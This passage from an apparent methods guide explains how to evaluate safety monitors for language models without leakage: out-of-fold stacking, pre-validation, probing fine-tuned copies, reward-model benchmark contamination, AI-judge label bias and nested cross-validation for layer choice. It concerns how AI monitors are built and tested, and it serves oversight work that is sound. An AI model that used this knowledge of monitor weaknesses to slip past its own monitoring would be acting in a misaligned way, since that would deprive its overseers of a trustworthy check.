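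1. Divide the 2,000 prompts into five folds, keeping groups together.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on four folds. Use it to score the 400 prompts in the fifth, for example by its probability of refusing.
3. Repeat this for the other four folds, starting from the original model each time, until all 2,000 prompts have an out-of-fold score.
4. Train the second stage on these scores, the filter's outputs and the labels.
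5. Fine-tune one more copy on all 2,000 prompts. For a new prompt, this copy supplies the score that the second stage uses.

*A Leakage-Free Stacked Ensemble Method for Multiclass Classification* (2026) states the general condition that no model may use the label $y_i$ when producing any of the second stage's inputs for example $i$.

Without out-of-fold scores, the second stage gives the first stage's scores too much weight and does worse on new inputs, as in the earlier example with a keyword filter. Chen, Mueller and colleagues (2022) call this label leakage in *A Robust Stacking Framework for Training Deep Graph Models*, and note that even slight overfitting in the first stage can cause it. Shang and colleagues produced a severe case with simulated data, predicting a trait such as height from 5,000 genetic variants and a few other measurements in 300 people. When the genetic score came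 from a model fitted to all 300, the combined prediction did worse on new people than always guessing the average. Its $R^2$, the share of variation it explained, was −0.29, compared with 0.70 when out-of-fold scores were used.

The form of the first stage's output also matters. Ting and Witten compared passing on each model's chosen class with passing on its probabilities for every class. Stacking with probabilities and a linear second stage beat the best single model on nine of ten datasets and tied on the tenth, but the advantage was much less consistent with chosen classes. A safety team should therefore pass on a refusal probability of 0.6 rather than round it to "refuse".

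The fifth step introduces a small mismatch, because the second stage is trained on scores from models trained on 1,600 prompts but then receives scores from one trained on 2,000. Chen and colleagues avoid the final refit and score a new input by averaging the fold models. *AutoGluon-Tabular* (2020), which describes a system that builds such stacks automatically, also repeats the division into folds several times and averages the out-of-fold scores to reduce noise. Averaging is practical for small models, but an operator who serves one language model would have to run five on every prompt and would lose the main advantage of a probe.

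The out-of-fold scores keep the second stage's training data clean, but testing that stage requires another precaution. If the team cross-validates only the second stage on the 2,000 scores, a test prompt's own score won't depend on its label, but the training prompts' scores will, because the models that produced them had trained on the test prompt. To prevent this, Ting and Witten first set aside an outer test fold, then ran the complete stacking procedure on the rest. With ten outer and ten inner folds, each type of first-stage model must be fitted 110 times, including the refits.

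This remaining leak seems to be small in practice. Roth predicted that stacking with out-of-fold scores would inflate the AUROC by more than 0.3 standard deviations, measured across datasets. The change was −0.22 standard deviations, so the scores were slightly too low if anything. The experiment used tables that typically had 18 features, and nobody appears to have repeated it with fine-tuned language models.

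### Pre-validation and its significance test

A team may also want to know whether a probe adds anything to its existing filter. Medical researchers have the same problem when they derive a new predictor from gene measurements and compare it with standard clinical predictors on the same patients. The new predictor has an unfair advantage because it was fitted to those patients' outcomes. In 2002, Tibshirani and Efron proposed replacing it with its out-of-fold version, a method they called pre-validation.

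Ordinary cross-validation would make the comparison separately in each fold. With 50 patients and five folds, each comparison would have only ten patients, too few to judge six predictors. Pre-validation collects the out-of-fold predictions and then makes one comparison with all 50.

Höfling and Tibshirani (2008), in *A Study of Pre-Validation*, applied this to a breast cancer dataset with 78 patients and 4,918 genes. The original researchers had chosen the 70 genes that correlated best with the patients' outcomes and averaged them over the patients who did well. They classified each patient by how closely her genes matched this average. Höfling and Tibshirani put the resulting prediction into a logistic regression with six clinical predictors, such as age and tumour size.

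When the gene predictor had been fitted to all 78 patients, its coefficient was 4.10. With ten-fold pre-validation, which repeats the choice of genes in every fold, it was 1.54. A bad result on the gene test then multiplied the odds of a poor outcome by about 5 instead of 60, and the p-value rose from 0.00009 to 0.015. For a second gene model, a penalised regression that selects its own genes, the coefficient fell from 5.62 to 0.72 and was no longer statistically significant.

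The leak had also distorted the other coefficients. In the regression with the second gene model, the coefficient for age changed from 1.05 to −1.28. A team that fits a probe's score and a keyword filter in one regression could misjudge the filter in the same way.

Pre-validation generally gives a sound coefficient, but the usual significance test is still unreliable, because the patients' outcomes contribute to each other's scores and the test statistic is not normally distributed. For a least squares first stage with 20 useless features, the limiting distribution given earlier implies that a one-sided test at the 5% level will give a false positive about 9% of the time.

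Höfling and Tibshirani proposed a permutation test instead, which compares the statistic with its values after random shuffling. On the breast cancer data, this test gave weaker evidence for the original gene predictor. Averaged over 100 ways of dividing the patients into folds, the p-value was 0.046 with the usual test and between 0.050 and 0.139 with three versions of the permutation test.

Shuffling can also go wrong if the genes are correlated with the clinical measurements, as Shang and colleagues point out. They derive the correct distribution for two kinds of first stage, least squares and ridge regression. For other kinds they simulate it:

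1. Predict the outcomes from the clinical measurements alone, and record the errors.
2. Draw errors at random from this list, with repetition, and add them to the predictions. This gives artificial outcomes to which the genes contribute nothing beyond the clinical measurements.
3. Run the complete pre-validation procedure on the artificial outcomes and record the test statistic.
4. Repeat this many times, and compare the real statistic with the results.

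In their simulations, this test gave false positives 0% to 7% of the time, against a target of 5%, and detected real effects at least 94% of the time. They also analysed a larger breast cancer dataset of 295 patients, where the finding survived correction for the leak. Pre-validation lowered the gene score's coefficient from 3.95 to 1.28, but the score was still highly significant, and the error on held-out patients fell from 45% to 41%.

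Few safety teams could use this remedy directly, because each simulated set of labels would require another round of fine-tuning. It is much easier to compare the filter's accuracy with and without the probe on fresh test prompts, where ordinary paired tests are valid.

### Why activations can't simply be pooled

Stacking and pre-validation pass one or a few numbers from one stage to the next. A refusal probability of 0.8 means roughly the same thing whichever fold model produced it. But a probe takes thousands of numbers as input, and their meaning depends on the model. If one fold model represents harm mainly in entry 12 of the activation vector and another mainly in entry 40, a probe trained on the first will weight the wrong entry when applied to the second.

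The loss depends on how far the relevant direction has turned. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on one fold model, the scores are roughly normal, and the activations vary equally in all directions. In a second model that separates the classes just as well, but along a direction at an angle $\theta$ to the first, the same probe has an AUROC of

$$\Phi(1.645\cos\theta)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the normal distribution function. This gives 0.91 at 35 degrees, 0.79 at 60 degrees and 0.5 at a right angle.

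Fold models start from the same weights, so their coordinates are probably similar. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that lenses, small linear maps that predict the next token from a layer's activations, can transfer between related models. Lenses trained on the 13-billion-parameter model LLaMA worked well without retraining on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* cites similar findings for dictionaries, sets of directions used to rebuild a model's activations from a few components. Across three model families, dictionaries from the original models rebuilt the chat models' activations only 7% to 8% worse. But a dictionary from the first two-billion-parameter Gemma model worked poorly on its chat version, so a shared starting point doesn't guarantee similar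 coordinates.

All these studies compare an original model with a fine-tuned one. The team needs to know whether two fine-tuned copies have similar representations, particularly along the direction that fine-tuning on harm labels has strengthened. In five-fold cross-fitting, any two copies share 1,200 of their 1,600 training prompts, which should keep their representations similar, but the team would have to check this.

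Even if the directions agree, one copy may give all its prompts higher scores than another copy gives any of its own. The pooled AUROC can then be 0.75, as in the earlier example of seen and fresh prompts, even though each copy ranks its own prompts perfectly. Scalar scores can have this problem too, so the team should compute the AUROC for each fold and then average the results.

Pooling can also create a new leak. In Zolfaghari's experiments, a probe could distinguish two copies of a model almost perfectly, even after fine-tuning on random data unrelated to honesty. If one fold contains more harmful prompts than the others, a probe trained on pooled activations can predict harm by detecting which copy processed the prompt, but this doesn't help on new prompts. Giving every fold the same share of harmful prompts removes most of this leak.

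Finally, the team will deploy a sixth copy, fine-tuned on all the prompts. The pooled out-of-fold activations come only from the other five copies, so a probe trained on them would have no training data from the model it has to monitor.

### Choosing a design

The first way around this is to *cross-fit scalar scores only*. Each fold model produces a score, such as a refusal probability, and the second stage never uses activations. This suits a monitor that combines several scores. It doesn't help a team that wants to find information in the activations that is missing from the model's outputs.

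Alternatively, the team can *train and test one probe per fold model*. In each of five rounds, it sets aside 400 prompts for testing, fine-tunes a copy of the model on, say, 1,000 of the others, trains a probe on the remaining 600, and tests the probe on the 400. The probe's training and test activations come from the same copy, so their coordinates match. Over the five rounds, every prompt is tested once, using a model copy and a probe that were not trained on it.

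The simplest design is to fine-tune once and *keep one held-out split* of prompts for the probe. The team can divide these prompts into probe, selection and test data, as in the four-way split. If that makes the sets too small, it can cross-validate the probe on them, because one model has produced all the activations. Suppose the team fine-tunes on 1,000 prompts and runs five-fold cross-validation on the other 1,000. Each probe trains on 800 fresh prompts, and all 1,000 contribute to the test score. The code is the same as in the flawed pipeline, but the model has not trained on any of these prompts. The team still has to choose any layer or settings within the training folds.

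The designs differ most in how many times the team has to fine-tune the model. The table assumes 2,000 prompts and five folds.

| Design | Fine-tuning runs | Fresh test prompts | The test score describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-way split | 1 | 500 | The deployed monitor |
| One model, probe cross-validated on held-out prompts | 1 | 1,000 | Probe training on the deployed model |
| One probe per fold model | 5, plus 1 to deploy | 2,000 | The whole procedure |
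| Cross-fitted scores with an outer test loop | 30, plus 6 to deploy | 2,000 | The whole procedure |

The last row follows from the outer loop. Each of the five outer rounds needs six runs: five inner fine-tuning runs and a refit. The team then repeats those six runs on all the data to build the monitor. If the team skips the outer loop and relies on Roth's finding that the remaining leak is small, it needs only the final six runs.

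Most teams with a large model can realistically use only the two designs that need a single fine-tuning run. Of these, the four-way split tests the exact monitor that will be deployed, while cross-validating the probe makes better use of a few hundred labels. Fine-tuning a separate model for each fold makes sense when each run takes little compute, or when a researcher wants to know how well a training recipe works in general.

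An average over fold models is also less precise than you would expect from 2,000 test prompts. Using large held-out sets, Roth found that the usual 95% confidence intervals from five-fold cross-validation contained the held-out AUROC only 55% of the time. These intervals are based on the standard deviation of the five fold results divided by $\sqrt{5}$, which assumes that the folds are independent. Leaving out the division raised the coverage to about 87%. For fold accuracies of 88%, 89%, 90%, 91% and 92%, the usual interval is 90% plus or minus 1.4 points, and the wider one is plus or minus 3.1.

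The average over the fold models doesn't include the deployed copy. That copy has usually trained on more data and may be slightly better, but its fine-tuning run could also have gone wrong when none of the others did. A team can check for this by keeping a small set of prompts out of every fold and testing only the final monitor on it. With 300 independent prompts and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 1.7 points, which is small enough to reveal a failed run but not a loss of one or two points.

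## Reward models and AI judges as earlier stages

Cross-fitting works best for a stage that passes on a single number, as a reward model does. Many teams also use an AI judge, a language model prompted to grade responses or to label prompts as harmful or harmless. A monitor can take the score from a reward model or judge as an input, a probe can read the model's activations, or the team can use its verdicts as labels. Scores and activations can leak labels in the same way as fine-tuning. Using a judge's verdicts as test labels causes a further problem, because the judge's mistakes become part of the test.

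### Scores as inputs

Reward models learn from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a judgement of which response is better. The usual training method, named after Bradley and Terry, models the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ as

$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. Training adjusts $r$ to make the choices in the data as likely as possible.

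If the team's annotators choose between a refusal and an answer for each of the 2,000 prompts, each preference is effectively a harm label. Training the reward model on these preferences pushes the refusal's score above the answer's on harmful prompts and below it on harmless ones. If a classifier then uses the difference between the two scores as an input, that input already reflects each prompt's own label, so the team needs out-of-fold reward scores.

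A team that downloads a reward model usually can't refit it, so it has to check the training data instead. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) describes two reward models trained on about 80,000 public preference pairs. Of these, 6,709 come from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset with harm labels. Liu and colleagues turned the labels into preferences as in the example, with refusals as the preferred responses to harmful prompts. If a team uses a Skywork score as an input to a monitor and tests the monitor on those prompts, it is testing on examples the reward model was trained on.

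An older reward model, ArmoRM, chose which response was labeled better in 73% of the Skywork pairs. The team's table of stages therefore needs a row for ArmoRM too, because the labels it was trained on could affect its choices and, through them, the Skywork scores.

### Several comparisons per prompt

Preference data need a different split, because the same prompt and responses usually occur in several comparisons. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses gives $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so each prompt produced between 6 and 36. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all comparisons from one prompt together.

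Randomly splitting the comparisons into training and test data also causes problems. The six comparisons below come from two prompts with three responses each.

| Row | Prompt | Better | Worse | Random split | Split by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How do I pick a lock? | A | B | Training | Training |
| 2 | How do I pick a lock? | B | C | Training | Training |
| 3 | How do I pick a lock? | A | C | Test | Training |
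| 4 | How do I sharpen a knife? | D | E | Training | Test |
| 5 | How do I sharpen a knife? | E | F | Test | Test |
| 6 | How do I sharpen a knife? | D | F | Training | Test |

A reward model gives each response one score. If it fits rows 1 and 2, it scores A above B and B above C, so it must also score A above C and get row 3 right. Row 3 is therefore useless as a test under the random split. The training rows don't determine the answer to row 5, but the reward model has still trained on that row's prompt and both responses. Splitting by prompt avoids both problems.

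If we hold out one random comparison from a ranking of $K$ responses, the remaining comparisons imply its result unless the two responses are neighbours in the ranking. Of the $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, $K-1$ are neighbours, so the chance that the result is implied is $1 - 2/K$. This is 50% for four responses and 78% for nine.

Researchers may also group examples for reasons other than identical prompts. In *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained models to rank children's stories that a language model had written for 343 combinations of age, moral and culture. They kept all the stories for each combination in the same set.

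Stock responses are harder to handle. If every harmful prompt gets the same refusal, grouping by response would put all those prompts into one group. The team can instead split by prompt and also test on refusals with new wording.

Researchers can also hold out annotators. The InstructGPT team divided its annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the fifth group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for annotators in the training set. Sharing annotators between training and test data would have raised the measured accuracy by about three points.

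### Overlap with RewardBench

Splitting by prompt doesn't help if the test is a public benchmark whose prompts are already in the training data. *RewardBench* (2024) tests whether reward models give the better of two responses a higher score, on prompts about chat, reasoning and safety. Nathan Lambert (natolambert), who maintains its leaderboard, reported in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)* that some of the top models had trained on its prompts. The Skywork training data contained prompts that shared a run of at least seven words with 673 RewardBench prompts. Of those 673, 530 were about mathematics or programming, and 65 tested whether a model prefers responses that refuse harmful requests.

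Most of the overlap came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset of prompts that the language model Llama 3.1 405B wrote when given an empty conversation, so apparently nobody had copied the benchmark. Lambert thinks Meta had probably trained Llama on some of the benchmark's prompts, which Llama then reproduced.

Liu and colleagues removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs and used Lambert's script to count the overlap in several datasets.

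| Training data | Training prompts that match RewardBench | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork, original | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork, cleaned | 445 | 460 |

The cleaning removed 92% of the matching training prompts but reduced the number of affected benchmark prompts by only 32%. The 32% figure matters more for a test score, because a single remaining copy means the model has seen the test prompt in training.

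After retraining on the cleaned data, the smaller model's average on RewardBench rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger one's from 93.8 to 94.3. Removing every remaining match gave nearly the same results. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflict with the benchmark's. The scores probably also didn't fall because ArmoRM had labelled new responses from Llama, so the overlapping pairs shared the benchmark's prompts but not its responses or labels.

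A newer benchmark supports the view that this overlap did little harm. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected mostly unpublished prompts from real users. On this benchmark, the larger Skywork model scored 75.8 when trained on the original data and 75.3 when trained on the cleaned data. If the overlap had inflated the original model's score on the first benchmark, its score should have fallen more than the cleaned model's on the second, but it fell less. Reward models in general score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, but that drop doesn't measure contamination because the new test is harder, with four responses to choose from instead of two.

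Data described as "cleaned" has been checked only against particular benchmarks and may still overlap with others. *BiasReducer* (2026) started with 77,004 pairs from the cleaned Skywork data and had 66,850 left after removing overlaps with its own evaluation benchmarks.

Wang (2025) points out in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that searching for matching runs of words can miss reworded prompts. Wang therefore tested for overfitting indirectly. The prompts for 154 questions in another benchmark, JudgeBench, ask for the answer letter to be repeated five times. Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters, a change that shouldn't affect which response is better. The accuracy of a later Skywork model, trained on 40 million pairs, fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, while four related models lost 4.6 to 5.9 percentage points. The larger drop suggests that the model had adapted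 to the benchmark's format. It doesn't prove that the model had trained on the answers, and the developers have not released the training data.

### Probing a reward model or judge

A reward model's activations reflect its training labels, just as a fine-tuned model's do, so a probe on them needs test prompts that weren't used to train either the reward model or the probe. With a public reward model, new prompts are the safest choice. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), which probes reward models for several kinds of preference, takes its data from the validation sets of public datasets because developers usually leave those out of training. This makes overlap with the reward model's training data less likely but doesn't rule it out.

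A judge that the team has only prompted is easier to probe, because no stage has been fitted to the team's labels. The exceptions are when the judge's prompt contains labelled examples or its original training included public test data.

Even without leakage, a probe trained on expert ratings may beat the judge's own score just by learning how the experts use the rating scale. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) trained probes on expert ratings of summaries. To control for this effect, it also trained baselines on the same ratings, using only the judge's output probabilities. For fluency, one simple baseline raised the agreement between the judge Gemma 3 and the experts from −0.42 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe still beat the best baseline in seven of eight comparisons, so the activations did contain additional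 information about the ratings. A safety team can make the same comparison by training a small classifier on the judge's score alone.

### Verdicts as labels and filters

When the same judge labels both the training and the test prompts, its mistakes get into both sets of labels. A probe can learn those mistakes, and the test then counts them as correct answers, even if no prompt appears in both sets. The fix is to have people label the test prompts, or at least to use an unrelated judge. Otherwise the score measures agreement with the judge, as *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) acknowledges about its own results. There, a model calibrated against human experts labelled 39 of the 54 test cases.

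Filters can distort a score even if every remaining label is right. For the factual questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had two language models judge each response and kept it only if they agreed. Like dropping prompts that annotators disagree on, this tends to remove difficult cases. Suppose two judges agree on 82% of a team's prompts, and the monitor is right on 95% of those but 70% of the rest. The monitor then scores 95% on the filtered test but would score 90.5% on all the prompts. The team should keep the disputed prompts in its test and have people label them.

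Liu and colleagues used a stronger filter on their training data, keeping adversarial safety pairs only if an earlier version of their reward model had ranked them correctly. This filtering improved the next version's safety scores. The earlier version would score 100% on a test set filtered this way.

### Preference leakage

Using a different judge for the test may not be enough if the two judges are related. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied language models trained on text from a generator model and graded by a judge model. They define preference leakage as inflated grades caused by the generator and judge being related, which includes cases where they are the same model, one derives from the other, or both belong to the same family.

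In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. They then compared the students in pairs, with the three large models, the students' "teachers", as judges. For each student in a pair, they took its win rate under its own teacher, subtracted its average win rate under the pair's two teachers, and divided the result by that average. The preference leakage score is the mean of the two students' results. If each student wins 60% of the comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40% of those judged by the other teacher, the score is 20%.

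With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for LLaMA and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and LLaMA. The effect was large for two pairs of teachers and absent for the third, and a second student model gave a similar pattern. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the effect also depended on the relationship and the training method.

| Change to the experiment | Preference leakage score |
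|---|---|
| None (teacher and judge are the same model) | 23.6% |
| Teacher derived from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Judge from the same series as the teacher | 8.9% |
| Judge from the same family but another series | 2.8% |
| Teacher supplies preferences instead of answers | 5.2% |

The last row is the closest to a judge that labels training data, and the effect there is fairly small. Style also seems to explain much of the effect, since rewriting the answers in a neutral style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0% in a later test. A safety probe writes no answers whose style a judge could prefer, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to probes. The results do show that a judge can pass on its preferences to a student through training data, even when it identifies that student's answers no better than chance.

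Judges may also favour related models without any such training. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges favoured models from their own family, and 61% of the effect disappeared after adjusting for how predictable the text was to the judge. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that judges were slightly less likely to call their own family's responses unacceptable. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a judge's own model, and cites a study of 20 judges in which eight favoured their own output and nine did the reverse. When *CoEval* (2026) excluded judges from the same company as the model under test, scores moved by at most 0.016 and no ranking changed. Choosing an unrelated judge is a sensible precaution, but it may make little difference.

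Nahhas and colleagues use a judge from the Llama family for all the training and tuning labels, and a judge from the Yi family only for the final test labels. Sorting stories by the first judge's scores gave a ranking quality of 0.69 according to the second, compared with 0.57 for a random order, so the judges partly agreed. But the correlation between their rankings was only about 0.33. Using separate judges keeps one judge's quirks from affecting both the training and test labels, but it doesn't show which judge is right.

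### How accurate is a probe that agrees with the judge?

Suppose a judge labels 2,000 fresh test prompts as harmful or harmless with 90% accuracy, and the team's probe agrees with the judge on 95% of the prompts. The 90% figure is realistic. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an AI judge agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9%of the time.

On the prompts where the probe and the judge agree, they are either both right or both wrong. Their accuracies can differ only because of the other 5%, where exactly one of them is right. If the probe is right on a share $y$ of these disagreements, its accuracy is

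$$0.90 + 0.05\,\big(y - (1 - y)\big) = 0.85 + 0.10\,y$$

The probe's true accuracy therefore lies between 85% and 95%. If its disagreements with the judge are independent of the judge's mistakes, the judge is also wrong in 10% of those disagreements, so $y$ is 0.1 and the probe's accuracy is 86%.

A perfect probe would agree with the judge only 90% of the time, so it would score lower on this test than the team's probe, which reaches 95%. To reach 95%, the team's probe must repeat at least half of the judge's mistakes, so its mistakes can't be independent of the judge's. We would expect this if the probe trained on that judge's labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a more general result in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Suppose a binary classifier supplies the labels for testing several others, each of which is right on every example the first gets right and on some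 that it gets wrong. The test then ranks those classifiers in reverse order of accuracy.

Human labels narrow the range of plausible values for the probe's accuracy, and the best prompts to label first are those where the probe and the judge disagree. If people label all 100 of these and side with the probe on 40, the probe's estimated accuracy is 89%, with a standard error of half a point and a 95% interval of about 88% to 90%. This assumes that the judge's accuracy on the full set of prompts is exactly 90%. If it is 87%, the estimate falls to 86%.

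A team that doesn't know the judge's accuracy should have people label a random sample of the test prompts. With 300 labels and a true accuracy of 89%, the standard error is 1.8 points. The judge's labels can reduce this slightly. Let $s$ be 1 when the probe matches the human label and 0 otherwise, and let $\tilde{s}$ be the same for the judge's label. With $n$ prompts that have both labels and $N$ others that have only the judge's, Dorner and colleagues describe the estimate

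$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\,(s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

The first term is the probe's agreement with the judge, and the second corrects for the judge's bias. With the best weight, a weighted version is never less precise than the human labels alone. In this example, even unlimited judge labels would give 300 human labels only the precision of about 344. The probe is wrong on 11% of prompts, and the judge makes the same mistake on 8% of prompts, so the judge misses most of the probe's errors. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

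Teams can also use a judge to estimate how many of a monitor's alarms are justified. Suppose the judge calls 30% of the flagged prompts harmful. If it recognises 90% of harmful prompts ($q_1$) and 80% of harmless ones ($q_0$), the corrected share is

$$\frac{0.30 + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.10}{0.70} = 14\%$$

so more than half of the apparent hits are the judge's false positives. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), who recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from a sample with human labels. In one of their examples, about 200 labels give a 95% interval less than ten points wide. For a monitor, the sample should come from the flagged prompts, because harmless prompts that fool the probe may fool the judge more often than harmless prompts in general.

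## Choosing layers, settings and thresholds

If a team compares test scores to choose a monitor's settings, it fits those choices to the test labels, which can inflate the final score even when the prompts are fresh and the labels are accurate. These settings include the layer and tokens the probe reads, how strongly its weights are regularised, the fine-tuning checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) and the alarm threshold. Unlike fine-tuning, a choice of layer can't store a label for every prompt, so it usually inflates the score less, but the inflation can still reach several points.

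### The best of 32 layers

Suppose a model has 32 layers, and a probe on any of them would be right on 85% of new prompts. A team tests all 32 probes on the same 200 prompts. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.5 points, so some probes score above 85% by luck and others below. If their errors were independent, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high. The best layer would appear to be right on about 90% of prompts, although it is no better than the rest.

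In practice, probes on neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes, so their scores differ less. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two probes, the expected inflation is roughly

$$c_k\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}\,\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $a$ is the true accuracy, $n$ is the number of test prompts, and $c_k$ is the expected value of the largest of $k$ independent standard normal variables. The table gives the inflation in percentage points for a true accuracy of 85%.

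| Probes compared | 200 prompts, independent errors | 200 prompts, correlation 0.8 | 2,000 prompts, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 32 | 5.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

If some layers really are better, part of the top-scoring layer's lead is genuine. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) separates that part from the effect of selecting on test scores, using models of electrical brain activity. It compares layers chosen by test score with layers chosen on separate validation data, in 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Choosing on validation data lowered the chosen layer's test score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In nine combinations, an intermediate layer beat the model's output when chosen by test score but did worse than the output when chosen on validation data. In 11 others, the intermediate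 layer's advantage was genuine. The largest of these advantages also appeared in an untrained copy of the model, so it came from the architecture, not training.

Some safety researchers already choose layers without using their test sets. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares all 32 layers of a model by cross-validated AUROC on the training data and picks the earliest of the best-scoring layers before testing the probes on separate evaluation sets. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which trains probes to detect sabotage, avoids the choice by using six layers at fixed depths, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model.

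Selection data must also resemble the inputs the monitor will face. When *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) chose layers using generic validation data, two of the probes ended up at layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B, where they were weak or close to chance on most evaluations. The main results use later layers, chosen with role-play data. A team in this position should look for better selection data. If it instead picks the layer that does best on the test data, it needs new test data to evaluate the probe.

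### Tuning outside the cross-validation loop

Cross-validation doesn't prevent this kind of inflation if the team uses the same folds to choose settings and to report the score. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the effect on at least 1,000 generated datasets of 40 samples, where each sample had 6,000 random features and a label unrelated to them. For each dataset, they tried many settings of a classifier, kept the one with the lowest cross-validated error, and reported that error. It averaged 37.8% for one type of classifier and 41.7% for another, when the true error was 50%. In more than a fifth of the datasets, the reported error was over 20 percentage points too low.

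They then repeated the tuning inside each fold for the first classifier, and the average rose to 54.2%. Varma and Simon attribute the four points above 50% to the slightly smaller training sets, but more training data can't help when the labels are random. A likelier cause is that they left out one sample at a time from two classes of 20. This leaves 19 samples of the missing sample's class and 20 of the other, which biases the classifier towards the wrong class. Keeping the class proportions the same in every fold avoids this.

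On real data the bias is smaller. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) used 13 benchmark datasets and a classifier with only two settings to tune. On every dataset, tuning on all the data before cross-validating gave a lower error rate than tuning inside each fold. The difference ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points and was often as large as the difference between competing classifiers. They also found that the bias varies between classifiers, so a team comparing two kinds of probe can't assume that it cancels out.

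Too much tuning can also make the classifier itself worse. For a second type of classifier, Cawley and Talbot gave each feature its own setting instead of one shared by all. The criterion used to pick the settings improved on all 13 datasets, but test error rose on nine of them, in one case from 4.4% to 8.6%. With a few hundred labels, a team may get a better probe by fixing the token position in advance and comparing a handful of layers than by searching every combination.

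Roth measured how much a score rises when the researcher picks the best of several configurations by their test scores. The best of ten had an AUROC 0.040 higher on average than a configuration picked at random, and the score rose on 92% of the datasets. The best of five gained 0.022. Some of the gain is real, because some configurations are better than others, but Roth attributes about 90% of it to luck on datasets of typical size, about 1,900 rows. This estimate uses the gain from picking the best of ten random seeds, 0.045, as a measure of pure luck. In a separate experiment, however, random forests gained only 0.016 from ten seeds, which would put the share due to luck nearer 40%.

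Trying more seeds did not help logistic regression, because it converges to the same weights each time. A linear probe trained to convergence should behave the same way, but fine-tuning runs differ from seed to seed. Stopping training when the test score peaked, which is similar to choosing a checkpoint by its test score, raised the AUROC by 0.008.

### Nested cross-validation

To tune and test on the same 2,000 prompts, the team has to repeat every choice inside each outer training fold, a procedure called nested cross-validation. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces it to Mervyn Stone, who described it decades before Varma and Simon. For a probe on a fine-tuned model, the steps below add tuning to the earlier design, which trains one probe per fold model.

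1. Divide the prompts into five outer folds, keeping groups together and the share of harmful prompts equal. Set one fold of 400 prompts aside.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on 1,000 of the other 1,600 prompts, saving a checkpoint after each epoch.
3. On the remaining 600 prompts, cross-validate a probe for every combination of checkpoint, layer, token position and regularisation strength. Keep the best combination.
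4. Train a probe with those settings on all 600 prompts, and set the threshold from the out-of-fold scores of the harmless ones.
5. Run the finished monitor on the 400 prompts from step 1 and record the results.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other four folds, starting from the original model each time, and average the results.
7. To build the monitor for deployment, carry out steps 2 to 4 on all 2,000 prompts.

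This still takes only six fine-tuning runs, because the team can store the activations and train thousands of probes on them. Comparing four fine-tuning learning rates would raise the total to 24 runs.

The five rounds may choose different layers, which is acceptable because the average describes the whole procedure, including its choice of layer. Wainer and Cawley (2018) point out in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* that the settings for deployment come from a final round of tuning on all the data, as in step 7.

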